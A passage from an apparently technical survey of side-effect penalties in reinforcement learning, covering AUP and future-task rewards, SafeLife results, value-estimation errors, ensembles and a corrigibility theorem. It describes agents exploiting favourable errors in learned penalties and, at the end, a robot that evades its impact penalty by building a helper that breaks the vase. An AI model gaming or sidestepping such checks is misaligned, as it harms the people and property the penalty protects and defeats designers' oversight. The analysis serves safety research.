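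The researchers identified 16 numbers as the best of four code lengths by looking at the hidden score, which a designer outside a benchmark would not have. With the default code of a single number, AUP earned less reward as the number of levels grew. Even the worst code length beat PPO, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing a length. But this result covers only one task, and the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. They test whether the agent can cope with a different arrangement of familiar parts, but not with a new kind of object.

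The AUP researchers did not run their agents on SafeLife's navigation task, which would have tested AUP's central idea more directly. In this task, the agent has to reach the exit by walking through either fragile green patterns or yellow patterns that grow back. A penalty based on lost ability should favour the yellow route, whereas a penalty based on the number of changed cells treats both kinds of damage alike. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, even mild state-difference penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them any safer.

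### The reviewers' objections

Five NeurIPS reviewers assessed *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. One considered it crucial to know whether the evaluation used held-out levels, and the final version states that it did not. The same reviewer saw the work as a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors.

Several reviewers wanted more comparisons, so the researchers added DQN. They declined to test relative reachability, or AUP with an independent random number for each state, because SafeLife has far too many states. They also knew of a team that had tried to train agents to preserve reachability and found even the append-still-easy task far too hard. One reviewer asked for safe reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise reward under explicit constraints, but the published comparison includes none.

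A reviewer also suggested using the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward. When the researchers tried this, the agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as plain PPO, because its attainable utility had not changed in step with the damage. Penalizing changes in learned Q-values therefore reduces side effects only if the auxiliary reward responds to what the agent breaks, as the encoder's reward evidently did to some extent.

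The same reviewer wondered whether an agent trained for longer would learn to satisfy the penalty while causing more harm. The researchers extended three runs on each task from 5 million to 15 million steps. AUP's side effects fell by 24 per cent on append-still-easy, 53 per cent on append-still and 12 per cent on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17 per cent on append-spawn. Three runs are too few to tell whether that rise is more than chance, but it occurred on the task with the most random environment and the second-best published result, behind append-still-easy.

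Other reviewers questioned the size of the effects. One found it hard to say what a given percentage of PPO's score would mean in a realistic environment. The researchers explained that half the score means roughly half as many disturbed green cells, but this doesn't answer the question about realistic environments. The same reviewer noted that the learning curves overlapped considerably. The shaded bands show one standard deviation across individual runs, and an average over 18 independent runs would be about four times as precise as a single run. However, runs on the same curriculum share the same eight levels, so the real precision may be closer to that of an average over four independent results, which is only twice as precise as a single result.

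Despite these objections, the reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* all agreed that the empirical results were significant and new. Their main remaining concern was the presentation of the theory.

### How the metric changes the ranking

Percentages of a harm score also depend on how the score is defined and which agent is used for comparison. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, examined both questions on append-still levels of 13 difficulties. They trained DQN and PPO agents without a penalty and tested each on 1,000 episodes at every difficulty. An agent passed an episode if it filled at least half of the blue squares and reached the exit within 1,000 steps. The harm score is expressed as a fraction of the green cells that would have existed without the agent, so destroying them all scores 1.

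| Agent | Episodes passed | Share of available reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random actions | 10% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

The DQN agent with the least training was the safest, but it passed fewer episodes than an agent that acted at random. Choosing an agent by its side effects alone would therefore mean choosing one that hardly ever completes its task.

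A combined score gives a different order. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* uses the formula

score = 75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

where reward and side effects are both fractions. For the DQN agent with 5 million steps, the first and last terms add up to 20.4 − 45.8, or −25.4. Even if its episodes took no time at all, the middle term would raise this only to −0.4. The PPO agent with 30 million steps scores at least 3.5, so it ranks higher whatever the episode lengths were. The weights in the formula are a value judgement about how much reward a given amount of damage is worth. With these weights, reducing side effects by 0.1 is worth as much as gaining 27 per cent of the available reward.

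Dividing by the number of green cells can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent destroys 4 of 8 green cells in a sparse level and 4 of 40 in a crowded one, while another destroys 1 of 8 and 12 of 40. The first agent destroys fewer cells in total (8 against 13) but a higher average fraction (0.30 against 0.21), so it looks less safe on the normalised score. The AUP experiments used totals, which give more weight to crowded levels.

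Burden and colleagues also point out that an agent can place its own cells so that a green pattern grows. The score then counts the additional green cells as damage and may exceed 1. They note that whether this is worse than destroying every green cell depends on what the cells represent. The usual score also ignores everything that isn't green. *SafeLife 1.0* reports that its simple penalty increased the disturbance of yellow patterns, because agents destroyed the new cells to bring the level closer to its starting state.

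For PPO, side effects increased as the reward in an episode went from 0 to about 40 per cent of the maximum, then decreased towards full reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that the worst episodes are those in which the agent only partly knows what to do. This makes the AUP results harder to interpret, because a penalty that measures impact poorly can still reduce side effects by making the agent more competent or nearly useless.

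### The future-task reward with learned values

Krakovna and colleagues compared exact and learned values more cleanly, though in much smaller worlds, by running the future-task reward in the same gridworlds with exact values and with UVFA estimates. The figures are the average number of side effects per episode, or of interferences in Sushi. The UVFA results are averaged over 50 seeds.

| Grid | No bonus | Exact values | UVFA |
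|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin, 2 boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin, 3 boxes | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 |
| Sushi, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Sushi, without reference agent | 0 | 1 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

The approximate bonus prevented 88 per cent of the side effects in Vase, 78 per cent in Box, and 74 and 65 per cent in the two versions of Soko-coin. It became less reliable as the grids grew more complicated, which suggests it may work less well in larger environments. The reference agent did not affect the side effects in these four tests, but in Sushi it removed nearly all the interference.

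Without the reference agent, the UVFA agent interfered less often than the exact agent, but only because its values were inaccurate. The exact bonus rewards taking the dish, and an agent with inaccurate values is less consistent in following both this bad incentive and the good incentive to protect the vase.

The average of 0.12 probably comes from a few agents that always break the vase, rather than from every agent breaking it occasionally. If 6 of the 50 agents broke the vase in every episode and the other 44 never did, the average would be 0.12 with a standard error of 0.05, as reported. The results for Box fit the same pattern, with 11 of the 50 agents causing the side effect in every episode and a standard error of 0.06. This pattern makes sense because the agents had stopped exploring by then and repeated whatever route they had learned. A designer who trains a single agent would then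 have roughly a one in eight chance of getting one that breaks the vase every time. A few test episodes would expose such an agent if the designer checked the vase, but the penalty is supposed to protect things that nobody is checking.

The network only partly explains the gap between the exact and approximate results. The UVFA agents also had a lower discount factor and, in Soko-coin, a tenth as many training episodes. The looser rule for choosing their weight β allowed a higher value, which if anything should have helped the approximate bonus.

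A reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether the extra variance in the reward might make training harder. The group agreed that changing the bonus while the agent learns probably makes training less stable and may explain some of the variation in the results. They had tried freezing the bonus after an initial exploration period, as AUP does in SafeLife, but this did not reduce the variation.

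Two reviewers also questioned the reliance on simple gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues replied that such tests were common in this area, but agreed that evaluation in more complex environments was important. According to the final assessment, their answers and proposed changes satisfied the reviewers. The experiments don't show whether the method works outside gridworlds. They also don't compare it with a state-difference penalty, so they can't show how much the future-task values add beyond a simple count of changes.

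### Later tests

Few later experiments are relevant to these results. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used different levels for training and testing, unlike the main AUP comparison. But its method trains a separate safety agent on the side-effect information that SafeLife supplies at each step. Environments without a built-in measure of harm lack this signal, so the results are weak evidence about penalties based on attainable values. Burden and colleagues used a wide range of levels but tested no impact penalty.

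The more recent work on AUP and related penalties described earlier stayed with small grids or avoided learned value networks.

A limited search of work from 2021 to 2026 found no independent replication of the AUP results in SafeLife or of the UVFA results. One may exist, but the published evidence for value-based penalties with trained networks comes mainly from two 2020 papers, each by researchers testing their own method. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* states that its experiments ran only once.

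A lack of code or compute is unlikely to prevent a replication. The code for SafeLife and for both methods is public, and repeating 18 runs each of AUP and PPO on one task would take about 250 GPU-hours. A replication could also test the agents on SafeLife's 100 benchmark levels, which they would not have seen before.

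## Tracing errors in the learned values into the penalty

Suppose every learned auxiliary Q-value is within ε of the true one. Each term of the AUP penalty is the absolute difference between two Q-values. In the worst case, one is too high by ε and the other too low by ε, so the term is off by 2ε. An average over any number of auxiliary rewards is therefore also off by at most 2ε. Turner and colleagues used the same step to prove that the penalty converges, and it also limits how much error unfinished training can add to the penalty.

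Without SCALE, as in SafeLife, an error of 2ε in the penalty changes the agent's reward by at most 2λε at each step. Added up over all future steps, this changes the agent's own values by at most

2λε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and the SafeLife settings of λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.97, the bound is 0.67, two thirds of the reward for reaching the exit. The policy that looks best under the faulty penalty can fall short of the best policy by up to 1.33, twice the bound, because the errors may overstate one policy's return and understate the other's.

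An ε of 0.1 is also optimistic. If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, their values can reach 33 at this γ, so 0.1 is 0.3 per cent of the range. An error of 3 per cent of the range raises the bound to 6.7, which is more than the agent earns for creating two living cells on blue squares.

The future-task reward has a tighter bound. Errors of up to ε in the learned values change the agent's total by at most βε, because the discounted weights of the bonuses add up to 1. The reference agent doesn't loosen this bound in a deterministic world, because if two estimates are each within ε of their true values, the smaller estimate is within ε of the smaller true value. But Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β up to 1,000, and at β = 30 an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 3.

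Both bounds depend on the largest error in the learned values across all states, which testing a sample of states cannot determine. Both are also worst-case bounds, and in practice the errors partly cancel.

### A small difference between two large estimates

At γ = 0.996, auxiliary values can be as high as 250, but two states one step apart can differ by at most 1. A network that is accurate to within 1 per cent can be off by 2.5 on each estimate, which is more than the entire effect of an ordinary step. Lowering γ to 0.97 reduces the highest value to 33 and the 1 per cent error to 0.33, while the limit on the difference stays at 1.

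Training does little to correct errors in the small differences between action values. Suppose two actions are worth 8.0 and 8.2, and the network returns 8.1 for both. Each squared error is only 0.01, so learning the difference would barely reduce the loss, but the penalty is 0 instead of 0.2.

The vase example shows the effect of noise. Suppose that each Q-value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors and Q-values are invented, so the results are calculated rather than measured.

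| Errors in the estimates | Expected penalty for stepping round the vase | Expected penalty for breaking it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 6 | 30 |
| Independent | 1.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between actions | 0.57 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Independent, with 27 more rewards unrelated to the vase | 16.9 | 22.4 | 1.3 |

The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.71. The difference is correct on average, but the penalty takes its absolute value, so errors in either direction count as impact. Even if an action has no effect on an auxiliary reward, the noise adds 0.56 to the penalty on average.

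Each additional auxiliary reward therefore adds another 0.56 to the penalty for every action except the no-op, so the noise accumulates instead of averaging out. A reward that doesn't depend on the vase adds nothing else. With 30 rewards, the penalty for breaking the vase is only a third larger than the penalty for walking past it. This may partly explain why SafeLife agents did badly with more than two auxiliary rewards.

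The no-op's penalty stays at exactly zero because the program subtracts the same estimate from itself, so noise favours doing nothing. At λ = 0.67, noise raises the expected deduction for an ordinary step from 0.006 to 0.048, while reaching the goal still yields 0.33. The robot can therefore take only six ordinary steps before the trip stops being worthwhile, compared with about 50 when the values are exact.

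Errors that all actions in a state share cancel when one Q-value is subtracted from another. If a network overestimates every Q-value in the living room by 5, the differences remain correct, but SCALE is wrong because it adds up the values themselves. A network uses largely the same weights to estimate the values of different actions, so much of its error may be shared. Only errors that affect some actions more than others distort the differences.

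### Taking the best of several noisy estimates

Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value over the next actions, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose that five actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The maximum is 9 only if all five estimates are low, which has a probability of 1/32, so the maximum averages 10.94. Each update then passes the excess back to earlier states. If every training target is too high by 0.1, the values end up too high by 0.1/(1 − γ), or 3.3 at γ = 0.97.

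This excess is larger where the estimates are noisier or more actions are nearly tied, so it doesn't fully cancel when the penalty compares two values. Suppose that breaking the vase leads to an unfamiliar state whose value for the flower reward is overestimated by 3. The measured value then falls from 8 to 5 instead of from 8 to 2, which halves the penalty. If a harmless action leads to a similarly overestimated state, AUP penalises it for a gain in ability that doesn't exist.

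The best recent measurements of this bias come from safe reinforcement learning, where the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events, such as touching a hazard, and limits how much cost the agent may incur. A *cost critic* is a network that estimates the future cost of an action. The agent favors actions with low estimated costs, so the bias is reversed and the estimates tend to be too low.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost estimates from the critics of two established methods with the real costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments.

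Gao and colleagues argue that the bias arises even though neither of these methods explicitly takes a minimum, because training moves the policy towards actions whose estimated cost is low, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. The same could happen in SafeLife, although the PPO version of AUP averages over the auxiliary policy's actions instead of taking a maximum.

### States and actions with too little data

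In SafeLife, the new policy reaches states that the auxiliary policy never visited, and the frozen Q-network has to extrapolate.

Bad extrapolation can make the penalty too weak or too broad. If the network returns nearly the same value for every action in an unfamiliar state, the penalty there is close to zero and does little to discourage damage. If the values vary erratically across actions, the penalty penalises every action except the no-op, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the area even if nothing in it is fragile. Side effects in SafeLife tended to increase with the number of levels, which fits the first pattern, but the encoder may also have represented many levels badly.

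Good data is especially important for the no-op because its Q-value is part of every comparison. If the no-op's value for flowers in the vase example is estimated as 7 instead of 8, and all the other estimates are correct, the penalty for stepping round the vase rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the penalty for breaking it falls from 6 to 5. This one error reduces the ratio from 30 to about 4, as much as independent noise in all the estimates did.

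Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents acted at random for 4,000 episodes, so they chose the no-op about one time in five. A trained auxiliary policy would probably choose it less often, because waiting usually does little to increase its reward. If it took the no-op on 1 per cent of its million steps, the network would have 10,000 examples of the no-op and 990,000 of other actions.

The settings in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* may make this worse. PPO gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the weight on this bonus was 0.01 for the auxiliary policy and 0.1 for the policy that learned the main task. The paper doesn't report how often the auxiliary policy waited. A simple fix would be to make the agent take the no-op on a fixed share of steps.

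### Losses that the auxiliary policy can't register

The Q-network in SafeLife estimates the returns of the auxiliary policy. If that policy never learned to use a vase, losing the vase doesn't change those returns, so even a perfectly accurate network's estimates won't reflect the loss.

If the auxiliary policy has only partly learned to use the vase, the penalty understates the loss from breaking it. A policy that displays flowers in the vase one time in three and otherwise uses the jug averages 4 before the breakage and 2 afterwards, so the measured loss is 2 instead of 6. The penalty also misses the loss if the auxiliary policy would soon have broken the vase itself. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward does not specifically discourage that policy from destroying green patterns.

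Correcting this error requires a better auxiliary policy. More data for the Q-network would not help, because the network already estimates the current policy's returns correctly. The error is also hard to detect, because the network's estimates would match the policy's actual returns if a designer compared them.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* shows that the auxiliary rewards increased during training. Their scale differs from run to run, so only the slope of each reward curve is informative. The slopes show that the policies were learning, but not how close they came to the optimum. Longer codes gave flatter curves and mostly led to more side effects, which is indirect evidence that poorly learned auxiliary tasks weaken the penalty.

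### Drift when everything learns at once

If the auxiliary network keeps learning while the policy trains, each update can change the penalty even for actions the update didn't target.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, analysed these unintended changes, which they call *churn*. When the network trains on action a in state s, its estimate for some other action b in state x changes by approximately

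α · k(x, b; s, a) · δ(s, a)

where α is the step size and δ is the error that the update is correcting. The factor k measures how similarly the two estimates depend on the network's weights. The difference between Q(x, b) and the no-op's value therefore changes by

α · δ(s, a) · [k(x, b; s, a) − k(x, ∅; s, a)]

Churn cancels in the penalty if the learned values of b and the no-op depend on the weights in the same way. Otherwise, the penalty for b changes even though the agent has learned nothing new about x.

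Tang and Berseth cite an earlier finding that a single update of DoubleDQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, changed which action had the highest Q-value in about 10 per cent of the stored states. In each of those states, the difference between two Q-values changed sign, and an impact penalty consists of such differences.

Churn can also build up. A change in the values alters the policy, which alters the data and targets for the next update, causing more churn. Tang and Berseth call this a chain effect. This effect can't fully explain the variation between the UVFA agents of Krakovna and colleagues, because the variation remained when they froze the bonus.

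### Whether the agent seeks out favourable errors

An agent trained on a penalty looks for actions with a low measured penalty, and some of these seem harmless only because the network is wrong. Suppose that every harmful shortcut has a true penalty of 6, and each measured penalty has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lowest measured penalty among ten shortcuts is 4.9 on average, and among a thousand it is 3.7. If λ makes a shortcut worthwhile only when its measured penalty is below 4, a given shortcut will almost never be worthwhile, but an agent that can search through a thousand will usually find one that is.

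In work on learned safety critics, Gao and colleagues attribute many of the violations during training to underestimated costs. Actions with high reward and high cost look safe, so the policy chooses them, and Bellman updates then spread the low estimates to earlier states.

They tested this explanation by correcting the critic's estimates. Their method stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It increases the extra cost when the estimates are below the observed costs and reduces it when they are above. The estimates moved close to the true costs, and violations fell. In four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, average costs stayed within the limit throughout training.

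Gao and colleagues tested whether the extra cost helped only by making the agents more cautious. They replaced it with fixed costs of 3, 5 and 15. All three reduced performance, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3. General caution is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The problem could be worse for a frozen auxiliary network. A cost critic is eventually trained on data from the states that attract the policy, which helps correct its errors there. The frozen network is not updated, so the agent can exploit the same error for the rest of training.

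The SafeLife results don't clearly show whether agents exploit errors in the learned values. If this were widespread, side effects should have risen across tasks in the longer training runs, but they rose on only one of the four. A direct test would record the measured penalty alongside the hidden harm score. If the penalty kept falling while the harm score stayed the same or rose, the agent would probably be exploiting the network's errors. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* plots reward, side effects and episode length over training, but not the penalty.

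With the future-task reward, the agent could benefit from reaching any state whose goal values are overestimated. The reference agent limits this benefit because each goal counts for the smaller of the values estimated for the two agents' states. An overestimate for the real agent's state can still hide a loss, but it can't raise the bonus above the estimated value for the reference agent's state.

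### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same purpose from different random starting points. If their errors are independent, averaging the Q-values of five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.22. In the vase example, the expected penalties become 0.78 and 6.5, and the ratio between them improves from 4 to 8.

The program has to average the Q-values before taking the absolute difference. Averaging five penalties instead would still give 1.7 for stepping round the vase, because each penalty already contains the upward bias.

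Safe reinforcement learning more often uses ensembles to make agents more cautious. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained several cost critics and used the highest of their estimates. Their agent has a cost budget for each episode. Before the agent acts, the program compares the highest predicted future cost of each candidate action with the remaining budget. If an action's predicted cost exceeds that budget by 2, the program multiplies the action's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14, which makes the agent much less likely to choose it.

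They prove that after any action

next margin ≥ current margin − critic error − effect of prediction error

The next margin is that of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The critic error counts only if the critic's estimate was lower than the cost of the step just taken plus the predicted cost from there on. The prediction error comes from a model of how the situation changes. With a margin of 0.8 and errors of 0.3 and 0.2, the next margin is at least 0.3. The result covers one step, and Kwon and colleagues state that it does not certify the agent's behaviour as a whole, since the agent can still choose an action with a negative margin.

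Kwon and colleagues compared this shield with the same kind of agent without it, on tasks that neither had trained on. In SafeDarkRoom, a navigation task, the training levels had obstacles and goals near the centre and the test levels had them near the edges. The shield increased the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and reduced the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In SafetyHalfCheetah, a running task, it reduced the cost by 81 per cent but also reduced the return by 39 per cent. That task had the largest prediction error of the five, and they suggest this made the shield too conservative.

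*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes its cost estimates pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its model of the environment is uncertain, instead of searching for the worst model that fits the data. If the cost so far plus the pessimistic future cost would exceed the budget, the agent switches to a prior policy known to be safe. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps the agent within its budget in every training episode.

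These methods don't carry over directly to impact penalties. Overestimating a cost is the safe kind of error, but neither direction is safe for attainable utility, because raising Q(s, a) hides a loss and exaggerates a gain. The designer would have to be pessimistic about the penalty itself, for instance by using the largest difference that any network in the ensemble gives for each auxiliary reward. With five networks, this raises the expected penalties in the vase example to about 3.3 and 9.0. Their ratio falls below 3, so the agent is more cautious about breaking the vase but much more reluctant to move at all.

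Ensembles also can't reveal an error that all their members share. If the networks all learn from the same auxiliary policy, and that policy never uses the vase, they will all predict that breaking the vase won't reduce value. Giving each network its own auxiliary policy might help, but in SafeLife each additional policy would take another million steps to train.

The memory that Gao and colleagues use needs observed costs, but an impact penalty is meant for side effects that nobody has listed. The designer can, however, observe auxiliary rewards. In a simulator, a program could take an action, follow the auxiliary policy from there and compare the return with the network's estimate. Repeating this for the no-op would check the penalty for the first action, except for losses that don't change the auxiliary policy's return.

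### Learning the difference and continuing to train

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests training a network on the difference between an action's value and the no-op's value. If the network's estimates of this difference were within ε, the penalty would also be within ε, instead of 2ε. The network would also no longer have to represent a small difference as part of two large numbers. No published impact penalty appears to use this approach.

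Training data is hard to get because an agent can observe the result of either the action or the no-op at a given moment, but not both. A simulator can run both with the same random events, so that chance affects the two results equally. Without a simulator, the program has to estimate the no-op's value from other visits to the state, so it again needs good data on the no-op.

Continued off-policy training would let the auxiliary networks learn from the new policy's experience, including in states that the auxiliary policy never visited. If a favourable error attracted the agent to a state, the networks would receive data there. But the agent would also have to try the no-op in those states, and learning optimal values this way brings back both the maximum and the drift.

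To reduce the drift, Tang and Berseth's method takes a separate batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs for them. This reduced the changes and improved learning in Atari-like games and simulated robot tasks, with both live and recorded data. In an impact penalty, the same term could steady the differences between the actions' values and the no-op's. The published tests measured task performance, so they don't show how accurate those differences would become.

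### A guarantee for learned utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a guarantee for an agent with learned utilities, one of which is based on AUP. The agent can act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it. Neither the agent nor the human can observe everything. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in that order, by enough that the task cannot outweigh the safety terms.

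The low-impact term, *belief-AUP*, uses expected values because the agent doesn't know the true state. It compares each auxiliary utility's expected value under the agent's beliefs before and after an action, then averages the absolute changes across utilities. If a utility is 1 when the off-switch works and 0 otherwise, and an action lowers the agent's probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, the utility's expected value changes by 0.3.

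These auxiliary utilities are arbitrary functions of the state with values between 0 and 1, so they measure lost ability only if the designer picks functions that do. The no-op is assumed to leave the world unchanged, so the term can also penalise changes the agent did not cause.

For a single round, let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility for any possible history, and let ε_ctrl be how far the agent's policy falls short of the optimum. A failure means that the agent acts or shuts down without waiting, lies, or has any impact above zero. Then

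probability of failure ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Each Δ is a safety margin, the least utility the agent gains by correcting one kind of failure. For example, if the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, the task utility is between −1 and 1, and the AUP penalty is always 0 or 1, then the margins are 4, 4 and 2, and their reciprocals add up to 1. If both errors are 0.02, the probability of failure is at most 10 per cent. But an error of 0.02 is only about 0.05 per cent of the total utility's range, which runs from −26 to 16.

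The theorem also assumes that the agent always has an option with no impact, and that the smallest non-zero penalty is large enough to outweigh the task. If that penalty is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. Both assumptions are hard to meet with attainable utilities, since penalties based on Q-values are often small but not zero, as when the robot steps round the vase.

Nayebi's abstract describes the guarantee in terms of mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every history. A mean squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 1 in one history out of 10,000, and an agent that looks for favourable errors may find that history.

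The version for several rounds also requires every margin to exceed

2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the largest possible size of the reward in one round. With the weights above, B_max is 26, so at γ = 0.97 the margins would have to exceed 1,681. Larger weights don't solve this, because they raise B_max too. Nayebi acknowledges that choosing the weights is enough only when γ is small, below 1/3 at best, and suggests clipping the rewards otherwise.

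The real limit on γ is lower because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. B_max is therefore more than 4 · α₄, while the margin for low impact is at most α₄, so the condition fails whenever γ is 1/9 or more. Clipping all rewards to the range from −M to M does not help when γ is at least 1/2. A violation can then lower the current reward by at most 2M, but later rewards can differ by a discounted total of up to 2M · γ/(1 − γ), which is at least as large.

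The limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because discounting makes later violations matter less to the agent. At γ = 0.05, the factor for five rounds is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000, or about 168,000. The errors would have to be tiny for the limit to stay below 1, even for an agent that almost ignores everything beyond its next step.

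## Checking what the penalty permits even when the values are exact

Lindner and colleagues count an effect as a side effect only if it would remain even with an oracle that found the best policy for the reward as written. This test also separates faults in the penalty's definition from errors in the learned values. If every auxiliary value is exact and the agent makes no mistakes, any harm it still does is harm that the penalty permits.

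### Whose ability the penalty measures

AUP and the future-task reward both measure what the agent itself could achieve. This is a good stand-in for what people could achieve if they act only through the agent, as a player acts through a single game character. It can fail when people share a house with the robot. If the robot leaves its box on the stairs and can climb over it, its own values hardly change, but a person with a walking frame can no longer get upstairs. Turner acknowledges in his dissertation that AUP does not model other agents.

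Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent benefits from ignoring others. Two agents must each make a box in a factory that has only one key. The agent that finishes first can save a step by leaving with the key. Penalizing that agent for losing its own abilities gives it no reason to return the key, because it can still use the key for any later task of its own.

Their remedy is to reward the agent for what others will be able to achieve. The designer supplies a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). They may belong to one other agent or to many. When the task ends in state s′, the agent receives

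α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ over V of P(V) · V(s′)

where r₁ is its own task reward. At every earlier step it receives only α₁ · r₁. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much its own reward and the others' prospects count.

Two variants replace the average. One takes the lowest V(s′), which protects whoever would be worst off. The other replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In a small example, agents take turns to play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next. Under the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst case, it minimises the distance for the agent furthest away. Under the third formula it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them. (The third formula can still permit harm if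 the agent makes up for it, for instance by breaking someone's vase and saving them an equally valuable amount of work.)

In another version of the factory experiment, both agents act at the same time, and the first receives a share α₂ of the other's reward. The second agent follows a fixed policy. With α₁ at 1, the results were:

| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
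|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key takes 1 point from the first agent and saves the second agent 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting takes 8 more points from the first agent and saves the second agent 8, so it only moves the loss from one agent to the other.

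A higher caring coefficient can also hurt a third party. In another grid, one agent loses 20 points whenever anyone crosses its garden. The acting agent cuts through the garden when its coefficient for that agent is 0 and walks around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the acting agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

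The designer no longer has to list side effects, but now needs to know what others value and what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning this by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution. If the distribution is wrong, a policy may seem to help people while harming them. The scale of each agent's rewards is also arbitrary, so one whose rewards are ten times larger counts ten times as much unless the coefficients correct for it. A negative α₂ would train the acting agent to do harm.

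### Using the agent's own values for others

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, avoid the need for other people's rewards. Their agent learns Q-functions for random auxiliary rewards, as in AUP, and uses them twice. A side-effect penalty averages the losses in the agent's own Q-values relative to the no-op. An empathy term evaluates the same Q-functions from the other person's state:

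empathy = average over i of [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)]

This term keeps its sign, so the agent gains reward for improving the other's position as well as losing reward for worsening it.

The test levels are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, some of which contain a trapped person, but the task reward doesn't account for the vats or the people. The table shows how the terms worked separately and together.

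| Level and measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the route, nobody inside: vats left whole | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Vat on the route, person inside: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Vat off the route, person inside: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The second row is the most revealing. Without any extra terms, the agent rescued the person by accident, because the vat was in its way. The side-effect penalty made it leave the vat alone, with the person still inside. Because the person was trapped by default, leaving them there incurred no penalty.

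The empathy term corrected this, but it depends on a convenient feature of the levels. The agent can climb into a vat itself and stay trapped until the episode ends, so its Q-values can reflect how bad that is. A robot that never eats would not learn from its own experience how bad an empty larder is. Tong and colleagues justify sharing Q-functions on the grounds that the agent and the others live in the same environment and can expect similar results from interacting with it, but this assumption becomes weaker the more people differ from the machine.

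### A helper outside the measure

An agent's own measured ability can stay the same while something it has built becomes far more capable. Naiff and Goel raised this problem for penalties on gains in ability. With the stepwise baseline, it also affects penalties on losses of ability.

Suppose the robot in the living room can assemble a second robot from parts in a cupboard. The AUP penalty compares how well the robot could do an auxiliary task if it switched to that task after one more step of assembly with how well it could do so after one step of waiting. Either way, the robot is still at the cupboard and can reach the window or the bookshelf equally fast, so the penalty for assembly is zero.

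The robot programs the helper to keep still if the robot ever starts on an auxiliary task, and otherwise to fetch the box by the shortest route. Switching the helper on therefore doesn't change any auxiliary value either. The robot then takes only the no-op, which is never penalized, while the helper carries the box through the gap and breaks the vase.

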